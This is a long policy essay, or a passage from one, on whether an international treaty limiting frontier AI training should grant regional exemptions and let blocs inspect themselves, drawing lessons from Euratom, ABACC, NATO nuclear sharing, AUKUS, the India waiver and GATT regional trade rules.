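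Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and fleets, one state's departure ended the treaty for everyone. Members had to give two years' notice, and Japan did so in 1934. Such a clause makes leaving less attractive because a state that leaves also frees its rivals. In an AI treaty, it would deter a country that expected to lose an open race from leaving, but a country that expected to win might welcome it.

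Leaving out a withdrawal clause would not keep a determined state in the treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw in narrow circumstances even if the treaty has no such clause, such as after a fundamental and unforeseen change. Finke thinks a sudden advance by a non-member might qualify. A clause with a notice period and a duty to give reasons would at least make withdrawal more orderly.

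A bloc can also use a withdrawal right to win the exemptions that the right is supposed to replace. Once it has joined, it can threaten to withdraw unless the others loosen its terms. A small member that tried this would probably fail, but the others would find it hard to refuse a bloc with a large share of the world's chips. Requiring a departing state to disable its larger clusters first, as MIRI proposes, would weaken the threat considerably. But it would also make the right less of an inducement for a reluctant bloc to join.

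Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no state outside the treaty could realistically develop frontier AI. An exemption that brought in the last capable outsider would meet that condition, but it would remove the need for the clause only if it kept the exempt bloc from training models at least as powerful as its rivals'. Otherwise, the members under the strict cap would fear the bloc as much as they had feared the outsider, and would have just as much reason to want a right to leave.

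## Whether a bloc can inspect itself

A bloc that accepts a treaty's full limits may still want to check its own compliance. Western European governments demanded this for nuclear material in the 1960s. Their regional organisation, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which dated from 1957, had its own inspectors, and several members didn't want anyone else's. Euratom and the IAEA eventually agreed to share the work, and Argentina and Brazil later made a similar arrangement. In both cases the regional inspectors do much of the checking, but the IAEA still reaches its own conclusion.

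### The argument over self-inspection

Euratom's six founders wanted to inspect each other without outsiders, partly because they feared industrial espionage. In a translated history on the International Panel on Fissile Materials website, Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet negotiator of the NPT, recalls that a senior French official objected to IAEA inspectors because they might be Russian. West Germany and Italy had the same objection, according to *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006) by George Bunn, who negotiated for the United States. Bunn adds that the two countries were also unsure about giving up the right to acquire nuclear weapons someday.

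The Soviet Union dismissed Euratom's system as self-inspection and wanted IAEA inspectors in every member state except France, which already had nuclear weapons. The United States first tried to satisfy its allies with a vague draft that accepted IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards". Safeguards are the accounting and inspection that show nuclear material has not gone into weapons.

But American officials worried about the precedent. One warned the national security adviser that the Soviet bloc and the Arab states might set up Euratoms of their own. A US paper in the National Security Archive argued that Washington would not rely on "Czechs inspecting Russians", so it could hardly ask Czechs or Russians to rely on West Europeans inspecting each other.

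The deputy director of the US arms control agency suggested a compromise in which Euratom's inspectors would act like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside accountants who check the books. Euratom's members could not agree on this, and in 1966 the United States left inspections out of its new draft.

Bunn and Timerbaev found a way round the deadlock in informal talks. Timerbaev suggested that states could accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states", an idea with a precedent in Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone. Neither delegation had authority to change its government's position, so each told its government that the resulting text was the other side's draft.

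The phrase survives in Article III(4) of the NPT, which does not mention Euratom. The article required Euratom's members to reach an agreement with the IAEA but left the details for later. The members other than France then signed the NPT, but delayed ratifying it until they had negotiated safeguards they could accept. The delay gave them considerable bargaining power. If negotiators on frontier AI also left the details for later, a bloc with many chips could gain bargaining power in the same way.

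### Who measures, who checks and who concludes

Seven states, Euratom and the IAEA signed an agreement in April 1973. *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (IAEA, 1973) sets out the division of work in detail.

The operator of a nuclear plant records the nuclear material that enters and leaves. Suppose a plant has 100 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 40 and ships 30. Its books should show 110 kilograms. If a physical count finds only 109, one kilogram is unaccounted for, perhaps because of a measurement error or because someone took it. Euratom collects the operators' reports, keeps accounts for all the member states and sends the IAEA an update every month.

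Euratom's inspectors also visit the plants. They tell the IAEA in advance what they will examine, so that it can decide which inspections to attend. Both organisations normally take samples from the same randomly selected batches. Under the original rules, IAEA inspectors were to rely on observing Euratom's inspectors wherever that was enough. But the IAEA also had to make independent measurements, and its inspectors could step in if an urgent and unforeseen problem would otherwise prevent the visit from achieving its purpose.

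The IAEA then draws its own conclusion. Its governing board can report a case to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted. The board does not have to prove that a state diverted any. Euratom and its members can take most disputes to arbitration, but not this finding. Without these rules, a region could hide evidence and benefit from the resulting doubt.

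The agreement also protects the region. Euratom can object to individual IAEA inspectors, although the IAEA's board may act if repeated refusals obstruct inspections. Euratom can also ask the IAEA to study sensitive plant designs on Euratom's premises instead of taking copies. The agreement limits the IAEA's normal inspection work at each plant, but only while Euratom does its own share and keeps sending reports. An AI treaty could use the same condition, so that the limit on central inspections lifted automatically if regional inspectors did less than their share.

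### Duplicated inspections and the 1992 reform

For years the two inspectorates duplicated much of each other's work. *Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 article by the IAEA officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo, estimates that the inspectorates together took more than 600 samples in 1990, when about half that number would have been enough. Each was also developing its own video surveillance system.

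In April 1992 the two organisations agreed on a New Partnership Approach. Under its main principle, "one job, one person", a single inspector from either organisation could do a task for both, with quality checks so that each could still rely on the result. An ordinary reactor, for instance, would have one full inventory check and three shorter inspections a year. Euratom's staff could install and remove sealed cameras designed to reveal tampering, and the two organisations would review the recordings together.

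The IAEA's inspection effort fell sharply. The figures below are in person-days of inspection a year, where a person-day is one inspector working for one day. Mixed-oxide fuel contains both plutonium and uranium.

| Place | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| First mixed-oxide fuel plant | About 650 | 330 |
| Second mixed-oxide fuel plant | About 410 | 290 |
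| All facilities under the agreement | About 3,000 | About 1,200 |

The reform doesn't explain the whole reduction, because two large facilities had shut down and the first mixed-oxide plant was not fully operating. The German plant is probably better evidence, since Thorstensen and Chitumbo attribute its 86 per cent reduction to fewer visits and smaller teams. But these figures measure inspection effort, not whether inspectors became better or worse at detecting cheating.

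The head of the IAEA, Hans Blix, told its board in June 1992 that a genuine partnership would be acceptable but an arrangement "tantamount to a delegation" of the agency's tasks would not. He used "delegation" to mean handing over responsibility for the result. Delegated inspection under an AI treaty need not hand over that responsibility, and could resemble the partnership he accepted.

### Former rivals inspecting each other

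Argentina and Brazil had long been rivals, and both had nuclear programmes that worried other countries. In 1991 they created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), under which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The inspectors therefore have a national reason to find violations, since a secret bomb programme next door would threaten their own country.

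The inspections followed a decade of better relations. ABACC traces closer nuclear cooperation to the 1980s, when the presidents of Argentina and Brazil met at Puerto Iguazú. So the inspections depended not only on rivalry but also on both governments wanting reassurance enough to open their plants.

Brazil and Argentina relied on the IAEA as well as on each other. In December 1991 they signed a four-party agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, which entered into force in March 1994. A participant quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* said that Brazil's Congress took two years to approve it, and that the delay was useful because it gave ABACC time to start work. A regional AI inspectorate could likewise begin before a treaty body was ready.

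ABACC and the IAEA divide the work much as Euratom and the IAEA do. In the text reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), ABACC keeps the central accounts, sends monthly updates and gives the IAEA a report on every inspection under the agreement. The IAEA makes independent measurements and can refer a case to the Security Council if it can't rule out a diversion. ABACC and the IAEA examine plant designs separately, whereas the 1973 agreement had Euratom and the IAEA do this jointly.

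In the agreement, the IAEA also promises to treat ABACC no less favourably than it treats other regional systems of comparable independence and technical effectiveness. American officials had predicted in the 1960s that other regions would want what Euratom got. This clause deals with that demand sensibly, because a new inspectorate can claim equal treatment only if it is comparably independent and effective.

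The two countries were less willing to accept the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA developed after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. Ordinary safeguards concentrate on material that a state has declared. The protocol gives the IAEA more information and wider access so it can look for undeclared activities.

In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, tightened its rules on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. It made the protocol a condition of sale but, for the time being, accepted a regional inspection arrangement approved by the IAEA instead. This accommodated Argentina and Brazil, neither of which had accepted the protocol. Brazil argued that it had already accepted enough inspection and that the nuclear-armed states should first make progress on disarmament.

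*The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes Argentina and Brazil's safeguards as strict, with joint inspections by the IAEA and ABACC. However, joint visits to declared plants are a poor substitute for a right to inspect undeclared sites. A regional AI inspectorate could likewise check every declared data centre carefully and miss a model being trained in an undeclared one.

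### Chips are easier to count than training runs

Nuclear accounting works because inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium. They can also adjust for how useful a material is in a weapon. Under the 1973 agreement, the "effective kilograms" of enriched uranium are its weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment. A tonne enriched to 4 per cent therefore counts as 1,000 × 0.04² = 1.6 effective kilograms, while 10 kilograms enriched to 90 per cent count as 10 × 0.9² = 8.1.

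AI chips are countable too. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments gave them access. They favour tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and developers can spread a training run across several sites.

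But a chip count doesn't reveal what the chips are doing. Inspectors would also need to account for their working time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. In 30 days it could perform

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × (2.6 × 10⁶) = 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would need only 3.9 per cent of that time, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the data centre's work to rule out a violation. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99.6 per cent.

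Large nuclear plants present a similar difficulty. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its annual accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms, enough for several bombs. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well as accounts. AI inspectors would need similar backup that runs continuously. The smaller data centre in the example could finish the prohibited run in about 28 hours, so quarterly visits and monthly reports could easily miss it.

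Accounts would also have to cover more than one region. A developer might split a prohibited run between data centres in two blocs and hide each half from the local inspectorate. Each inspectorate might see a small discrepancy, but only a central body with both sets of accounts could tell that the two discrepancies added up to a violation.

### What central inspectors would need to see

An outside inspector is not much use without access to a developer's records, which for AI could mean training code, model weights and confidential business data. A European developer might show these to an EU inspector but refuse to show them to a Chinese one, much as West Germany objected to Soviet nationals working for the IAEA.

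Scher and Thiergart discuss a method that resembles joint sampling. A developer would declare what its chips had done, and inspectors would rerun parts of the work to see whether the results matched. A regional inspectorate and the treaty body could choose those parts together at random, as Euratom and the IAEA do with batches of uranium. But someone has to provide a data centre that both sides trust to run the code without leaking it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

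Another method would reveal less of the code. Inspectors could limit how fast a group of chips communicates with the outside, while letting the chips communicate quickly with each other. The group could still answer users' questions, but it would be inefficient to use in a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips and think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring. This is one of the more promising options for a regional inspectorate, because central inspectors could check the equipment themselves without learning what the model was for.

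Military sites would be much harder to inspect. The 1973 agreement lets a state remove nuclear material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as a submarine reactor. The state must promise not to use the material in explosives, and the IAEA learns the total quantity but does not approve the activity. A similar clause for AI would be dangerous, because the same chips could train either a harmless logistics model or a very capable general-purpose one. The EU excludes military AI from its own law, so a regional inspectorate would have this gap from the start.

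Both nuclear precedents also covered only states without nuclear weapons. France was a member of Euratom but not a party to the 1973 agreement, and the NPT did not require the nuclear-armed powers to accept inspections. A treaty on frontier AI would most need to inspect the states that already have the most advanced technology. No leading power has let a regional inspectorate check its most important military programme.

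### Would members report each other?

Regional inspectors are more credible if their governments would gain by exposing a violation. This was clearly true of Argentina and Brazil, but it is less clear in a bloc that wants its own AI champion. If a French company secretly trained a more powerful model, Germany might welcome a European rival to American companies, and German inspectors might come under pressure to keep quiet.

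Members must also be able to accuse each other safely. Czech officials may have had plenty of reasons to distrust Moscow in the 1960s, but they could not safely have reported a Soviet violation. A bloc led by the United States or China could have the same problem, since a small member that depended on the leader for chips or military protection would risk a lot by accusing it. The treaty could reduce this risk by paying inspectors centrally and letting them report directly to the treaty body.

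The United States and China suit the ABACC model better than most blocs do. Each has strong reasons to catch the other cheating, and neither depends on the other for protection. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues supports separate American and Chinese verification of compliance, alongside a coalition body. The two countries would need to give each other enough access to reach their own conclusions, without having to trust each other's.

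### What a regional inspectorate could do now

The table applies Scher and Thiergart's technical assessments to a regional inspectorate. The assessments date from November 2024, so researchers may have made progress since then.

| Task | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Count chips at declared sites and install cameras | Possible now, with legal access |
| Interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Possible now, and useful for many kinds of violation |
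| Limit connections between groups of chips | Probably possible with minor changes, but difficult to secure against a state |
| Track chips remotely | Needs chips that resist tampering, so that an owner cannot fake their location |
| Prove that a data centre did not carry out a banned training run | No complete method that has been tested against a determined state |
| Confirm that inspectors tested the same model that a developer uses | Basic tools exist, but may not withstand a well-resourced state |

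A regional inspectorate could therefore start with the more familiar work of keeping a register of chips, visiting data centres and reporting to a central body, much as Euratom and ABACC do. It could not yet reliably assure other countries about everything those chips had computed. Scher and Thiergart suggest that more intrusive physical access could often make up for missing technology, but a bloc that wanted to inspect itself to keep foreign inspectors out would be especially reluctant to grant that access.

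### Nuclear material moves, but model weights can be copied

The most serious objection to the nuclear comparison is that someone can copy a trained model's weights and leave the originals in place, whereas taking uranium from a store may show up as a shortage at the next count. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send to another continent in about 11 minutes.

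Supporters of a training limit can fairly reply that inspectors would try to stop anyone from creating dangerous weights in the first place. A developer can't copy the chips it needs for training. The limit works if it is low enough and inspectors can enforce it, but it doesn't help with models that already exist or with powerful models that a treaty permits under licence.

For those models, inspectors could try to keep the weights inside a secure data centre and monitor how people used them there. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising. Slower outside connections might also help. At 10 megabits a second, copying the same model would take more than a week, giving inspectors more time to notice. But someone with physical access might carry out a storage drive, so guards and searches would matter as much as network controls.

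A copied model needs chips to run, so inspectors who tracked chips could make it hard to use a stolen model on a large scale. But ten Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could just about hold the weights in this example, and 16 would leave room to run the model. MIRI's draft would allow a cluster of that size outside monitored facilities. Tracking chips would therefore do more to prevent mass use than to prevent a small group from using a copied model for a cyberattack.

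The NPT's negotiators faced a similar problem, because a state could secretly pass on a weapon design. Bunn recalls that they thought such transfers would be very difficult to verify. Inspectors concentrated on uranium and plutonium because a design is useless without them. Losing model weights is more dangerous than losing a design in this respect, because the computers needed to run them are much easier to obtain than plutonium.

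Copying also weakens the case for treating a region as a single unit. Euratom notifies the IAEA when safeguarded material leaves its members' territory, and those shipments are slow and physical. No border check could reliably detect model weights leaving. A regional inspectorate would have to protect every data centre that held a dangerous model, and if members shared the model freely, a thief would need to find only the least secure copy.

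## Whether exemptions weaken the general rule

Looser rules in one region can affect everyone else even if no model is stolen. Companies may move restricted work there (leakage), and other states may claim the same terms for themselves (imitation). Either problem can occur without the other. Leakage depends on how easily chips, computing power and models cross borders, while imitation depends on how negotiators word an exemption and who decides on the next request.

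### Training moves to where the chips are

No AI treaty exists yet, so US export controls serve as a rough comparison for how companies might avoid one. The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries.

Many Chinese companies moved AI training abroad after the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. According to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres, usually leased from non-Chinese owners. Some work stayed in China because companies may not take private data out of the country. DeepSeek also trained in China, on Nvidia chips it had acquired before the bans.

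ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026, capacity rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power and about a third of what Chinese developers could use to train their most advanced models, the latter equal to roughly 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. These figures are uncertain. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third of the total, while the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expected a quarter by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

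The research institute Epoch AI tracks overseas computing power at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and about 94 per cent of it is in three data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia. An exemption for a small territory could therefore matter a great deal, even if the territory had no AI developers of its own when it joined the treaty.

This evidence shows that training can move quickly, but the companies moved to get chips, not to escape safety rules. A developer might not move abroad to avoid a few weeks of testing, but it would have a much stronger reason to move if the treaty banned the training run.

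### Rules that follow the company

The US Commerce Department tried to close the rental gap in November 2026. Under its new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). ChinaTalk puts that limit at about 760 H100s. The rule also covers companies from other countries under US arms embargoes.

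A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company operates. The department had already confirmed in May that a similar test applies to direct chip sales, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). Restricted companies also can't avoid the rule by hiring someone else to train their models, because it applies when a data centre's customers do that training through remote access, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

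A treaty could likewise apply the general limit to every developer with a parent company in a non-exempt state, so that an American company could not escape it by renting computers in an exempt bloc. But the treaty would need a much lower threshold than the US rule. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 760 H100s would reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty in about 15 days.

The US rule also has gaps. Chinese companies can still rent data centres inside the United States, and they need no licence for computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which videos to show. ChinaTalk notes that the operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Inspectors would have to check that chips supposedly ranking videos were not training a language model. An exemption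 for a particular activity could therefore allow much of the leakage that the rule was meant to stop.

Before the rule appeared, Chinese companies tried to reserve chip capacity abroad because they expected tighter controls, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. A treaty that announced the end of an exemption a year in advance could cause a similar rush to finish large training runs.

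Host countries may also resist losing an exemption. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* reports that most analysts expect Malaysia to lose the most from the US rule, because it gained the most from the data centre boom. Once a region has built data centres for foreign developers, its government has a financial reason to defend the exemption that attracted them.

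### Models can come back

Greenhouse gas emissions that move to countries with looser rules are easier to counter at the border than AI development that does the same. If a steelmaker relocates to a country with looser climate rules, the governments of its existing customers can charge duty on its steel. They would struggle to charge duty on a model that anyone can download.

If an exempt bloc's developers released their models openly, people in every other member state could use models that their own developers were not allowed to train. Most of China's leading AI companies release their best models openly, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and these models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. They are also popular, and American models' share of downloads from platforms such as Hugging Face fell from 60 to 16 per cent in four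 years, according to The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026).

Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, points out that many companies legitimately distil their own models to make smaller versions. But distilling an exempt bloc's model might let a developer elsewhere gain abilities that would otherwise have required a prohibited training run.

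Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes to the small gap between the United States and China. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation allows China to recover roughly half of that lead. Anthropic also blames distillation for the small gap, but it competes with the Chinese companies and wants tighter controls on them. China's embassy called such accusations against the developer Moonshot entirely unfounded.

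An exempt bloc would also put pressure on the states that kept to the limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals. Qian replies in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Without an answer, a government could always claim that it needed the exempt bloc's terms too.

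### NATO's nuclear weapons and Belarus

Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and Article II forbids the other members from receiving them. Yet the United States keeps nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and trains allied forces to use them in a war.

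The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) contains no exemption for NATO, whose nuclear sharing began in 1954. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, describes how American and Soviet negotiators accommodated this sharing in 1966. The United States gave up a plan for a nuclear force that allies would own and operate jointly. In return, Soviet negotiators dropped language prohibiting the training of allied forces and the placement of weapons on allied territory.

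In April 1967 the Americans gave the Soviets a written interpretation stating that the treaty did not deal with joint planning or with US-controlled weapons on allied soil, and would no longer apply once there was a decision to go to war. The Soviets accepted the document without comment. Alberque sees this silence as part of a successful bargain, and reports that both sides had agreed that the treaty would not deal with control of weapons in a general war.

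Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, doubts that the bargain bound other states. The United States published its interpretation of the treaty eight days after it opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that his country had signed without knowing of this interpretation. India had objected during the talks to any "special dispensation" for members of military alliances. Hood concludes that the treaty's wording doesn't settle whether stationing, training and joint planning are legal, but she thinks it does rule out handing weapons to allies in wartime, because nothing in the text suspends the treaty during a war.

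Russia later used the same ambiguity. It told the 2022 review conference that NATO's practice violated the treaty. About seven months later, in March 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would place nuclear weapons in Belarus. He argued that the United States had done the same with its allies for decades, so Russia could do it "without violating our obligations".

NATO's example gave Russia a defence for its arrangement with Belarus, but it probably wasn't Russia's main reason for making one, since Russia was at war with Ukraine and in confrontation with NATO. The practice has also spread slowly. More than half a century after the treaty opened for signature, the NATO and Belarus arrangements are the only current examples Hood's study covers. But members still can't agree whether either is legal. An early draft at the 2026 review conference expressed concern about possible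 new sharing arrangements, but a later draft removed this, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The conference still ended without consensus, mainly because of a dispute over Iran.

Defenders say that without the compromise there might have been no treaty. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025), a Russian account, calls the compromise essential to the treaty's conclusion, even though Moscow now considers NATO's practice illegal. West Germany mattered most, because it had the means to build a bomb and feared a large Soviet arsenal. Bonn was satisfied with the draft only after American officials gave it detailed assurances in January 1967. This is fairly good evidence that the exemption helped keep West Germany in the treaty, but it doesn't show that the exemption had to be kept from the other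 members.

### Nuclear submarines for Australia

The clause that lets Euratom's members take submarine fuel out of safeguards also appears in the IAEA's standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons. Before using it, a state must arrange with the agency how long the exemption will last and what the state will report, but the agency may not demand classified information.

The clause dates from the early 1970s, when some countries that the agency wanted to inspect, including Italy, were interested in nuclear-powered ships. For decades no state completed an arrangement under it. In September 2021, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership, under which Australia would obtain nuclear-powered submarines. In March 2023, Australia asked the IAEA to negotiate an arrangement under Article 14, Australia's version of the clause.

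The submarines' fuel is highly enriched uranium, which could also be used in a bomb. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the programme, and it would receive the fuel in sealed reactor units. China objected that the clause was never meant to cover a transfer of weapons-grade material from a nuclear-armed state, and argued that all the IAEA's members should decide the question. It proposed a resolution criticising the plan at the agency's 2022 conference but withdrew it.

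South Korea has since obtained something similar. It had wanted nuclear-powered submarines for years, but the United States was reluctant to help until President Trump approved the plan in October 2025. The following month, the two governments said they would work together on finding fuel. AUKUS probably made the request harder to refuse, but North Korea's own submarine programme gave Seoul a separate reason to make it. In 2022 Brazil opened talks with the IAEA on using its version of the clause, but its submarine project began in the 1970s, so it is a poor example of a country imitating AUKUS.

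Supporters of AUKUS argue that the clause keeps Australia inside the safeguards system, and that Australia's strict promises could become the standard for later users. But the clause does not require sealed fuel units or a promise not to enrich, so another state could claim the same right without making the same promises. If an AI treaty had a similar clause for military models, other states could follow much faster, because a submarine programme takes decades and a training run takes months.

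### One waiver for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 exemption for India covered one state rather than a region, but it shows what happens when an exemption names its beneficiary. Since 1992 the group's members had generally agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that placed all their nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. India did not qualify because it had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT.

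After strong American pressure, the group's 45 members agreed by consensus on 6 September 2008 to waive this condition for India. They based the waiver on India's commitments to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards, accept an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Their statement did not say that the waiver would end automatically if India tested a weapon, and it set no criteria for other countries to qualify for a waiver.

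Pakistan wanted the same waiver as India but did not get one. China sold it more reactors anyway, and argued that an agreement made before China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 covered the sales. China had been building reactors in Pakistan since the 1990s, so India's waiver did not start this trade, but it made objections from the United States and other supporters of the waiver less convincing.

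The dispute then moved to membership when India and Pakistan both applied to join the group in May 2016. China insisted on common criteria for countries outside the NPT, and the group admitted neither applicant. So the need for consensus prevented a second formal waiver, but a member could still rely on a different legal argument.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, defended the American nuclear deal with India because it would bring the country closer to the non-proliferation system. By 2014, India had put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. Critics replied that imported fuel for those reactors left more of India's own uranium for weapons. The exemption therefore brought India partly into the system, but it may also have helped the weapons production that the system was meant to limit.

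### Regional trade agreements

Countries have copied one another's use of exemptions most in trade. Under Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that cuts a tariff for one member must normally cut it for all members. Article XXIV exempts free-trade areas and customs unions, whose members remove tariffs among themselves. A customs union also has a common tariff for outsiders.

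The exemption's conditions are fairly demanding. Members of a bloc must remove barriers on "substantially all the trade" between them, must not raise barriers to outsiders overall, and must notify the other GATT members. The drafters wanted to allow real economic unions without letting countries give each other preferences on just a few products. But they never defined "substantially all", so if two countries freed 88 per cent of their trade and kept tariffs on farm goods, lawyers could argue either way about whether they qualified.

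GATT members set up working parties to review the agreements. By the end of 1994, 69 working parties had finished, and only six had agreed that the agreement they reviewed met the conditions. In the late 1950s, members reviewed the treaty that created the European Economic Community but could not agree on whether it was legal, and the Community went ahead. After that, it was hard to hold smaller blocs to a stricter standard.

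The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced these working parties with a permanent committee in 1996, but it too failed to reach agreed verdicts. Since 2006 the WTO's staff have written factual descriptions of new agreements without judging whether they are legal. States can still bring a dispute, and in 1999 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against Turkey, which had put quotas on Indian textiles when it formed a customs union with the EU. The conditions therefore have some force, but only if another member is willing to bring a case.

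GATT received 124 notifications of regional agreements between 1948 and 1994. By 2025 the WTO counted more than 370 agreements in force, although some rely on separate provisions for developing countries or services.

Economists disagree about whether this harmed the general rule. Nuno Limão found in 2006 that the United States had cut its general tariffs less on goods it also imported from preferential partners. Antoni Estevadeordal, Caroline Freund and Emanuel Ornelas found the opposite in 2008 for free-trade areas in Latin America, where countries that cut tariffs for their partners tended to cut them for outsiders too. Defenders add that European governments would have integrated anyway, and that Article XXIV kept them within GATT while they did.

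Trade agreements can spread without defeating GATT's purpose because they also lower barriers, though only for some countries. But a bloc that trained larger models than an AI treaty allowed would be doing what the treaty was meant to prevent. If even a few other blocs copied it, the general limit would have little effect.

### Regions with stricter rules

Regional rules can also be stricter than the global one. Article VII of the NPT protects the right of any group of states to ensure "the total absence of nuclear weapons in their respective territories". Hood recounts that Latin American governments had wanted the NPT itself to ban storing and deploying nuclear weapons on other countries' soil. The NPT did not include this ban, but these governments adopted it among themselves in 1967, and four other regions later did the same.

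Each treaty has a protocol in which the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. Ratifications as of 2026 are as follows.

| Treaty | Region | In force since | Nuclear powers that have ratified the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | Latin America and the Caribbean | 1969 | All five |
| Rarotonga | South Pacific | 1986 | China, France, Russia, United Kingdom |
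| Bangkok | Southeast Asia | 1997 | None known |
| Pelindaba | Africa | 2009 | China, France, Russia, United Kingdom |
| Semipalatinsk | Central Asia | 2009 | China, France, Russia, United Kingdom |

Some of the treaties have further protocols. Nuclear powers that join those for the South Pacific and Africa agree not to test weapons in the zone. Outside countries with territories in a zone, such as France in the Pacific, can join other protocols that require them to apply the zone's rules there. The United States has signed the South Pacific, African and Central Asian protocols, but its Senate has not approved them.

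The Bangkok treaty is more restrictive than the other nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties. Its zone includes waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, and its protocol would bar nuclear powers from using nuclear weapons against anyone from inside the zone. The nuclear powers objected that these terms could restrict their submarines and ships, though China has long said it is willing to sign the protocol.

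Even a strict regional treaty can contain an exemption. The Central Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty preserves its members' rights and duties under earlier agreements, including a 1992 security treaty with Russia. Western governments feared that this might let Russia bring nuclear weapons into the region. France and the United Kingdom eventually ratified the treaty's protocol after stating their own interpretations.

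A region could similarly ban training runs that a frontier AI treaty allowed under licence. Some developers would leave, but the treaty's general limit would still apply to them in any other member state. The region could also ask the United States and China to keep prohibited training out of its data centres. Judging by the nuclear protocols, both countries would be more likely to agree if the commitment did not restrict their armed forces. Each region that copied the ban would further reduce the number of places where risky training was legal.

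### Why some exemptions spread

Clear conditions did not limit regional trade agreements, because any group of members could use Article XXIV of the GATT and reviewers rarely agreed on whether a group had met the conditions. When they disagreed, the agreement stayed in force. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a waiver required consensus, so Pakistan did not get one when members disagreed. Whether consensus was needed to grant an exemption or to block it probably mattered more than the wording of the conditions.

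Naming one beneficiary in an exemption can limit other blocs' ability to formally claim the same one, but it invites complaints of favouritism. A better approach is to set conditions that other blocs could meet only by being equally safe, like the equal-treatment clause in the IAEA's agreement with Argentina and Brazil. NATO's exemption had no agreed conditions, so Russia could claim the same right without having to satisfy anyone.

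In the earlier formula for when an exemption is worthwhile, these safeguards would reduce the share of capacity held by imitators but do little about leakage. Even if only one bloc ever received looser training limits, its developers could still publish a dangerous model for everyone to download. Negotiators who granted such an exemption would at least need to cap the size of each training run, stop outside developers from using the bloc's data centres, and require the bloc to keep the resulting weights secure.

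## How regional arrangements entered the League Covenant and the UN Charter

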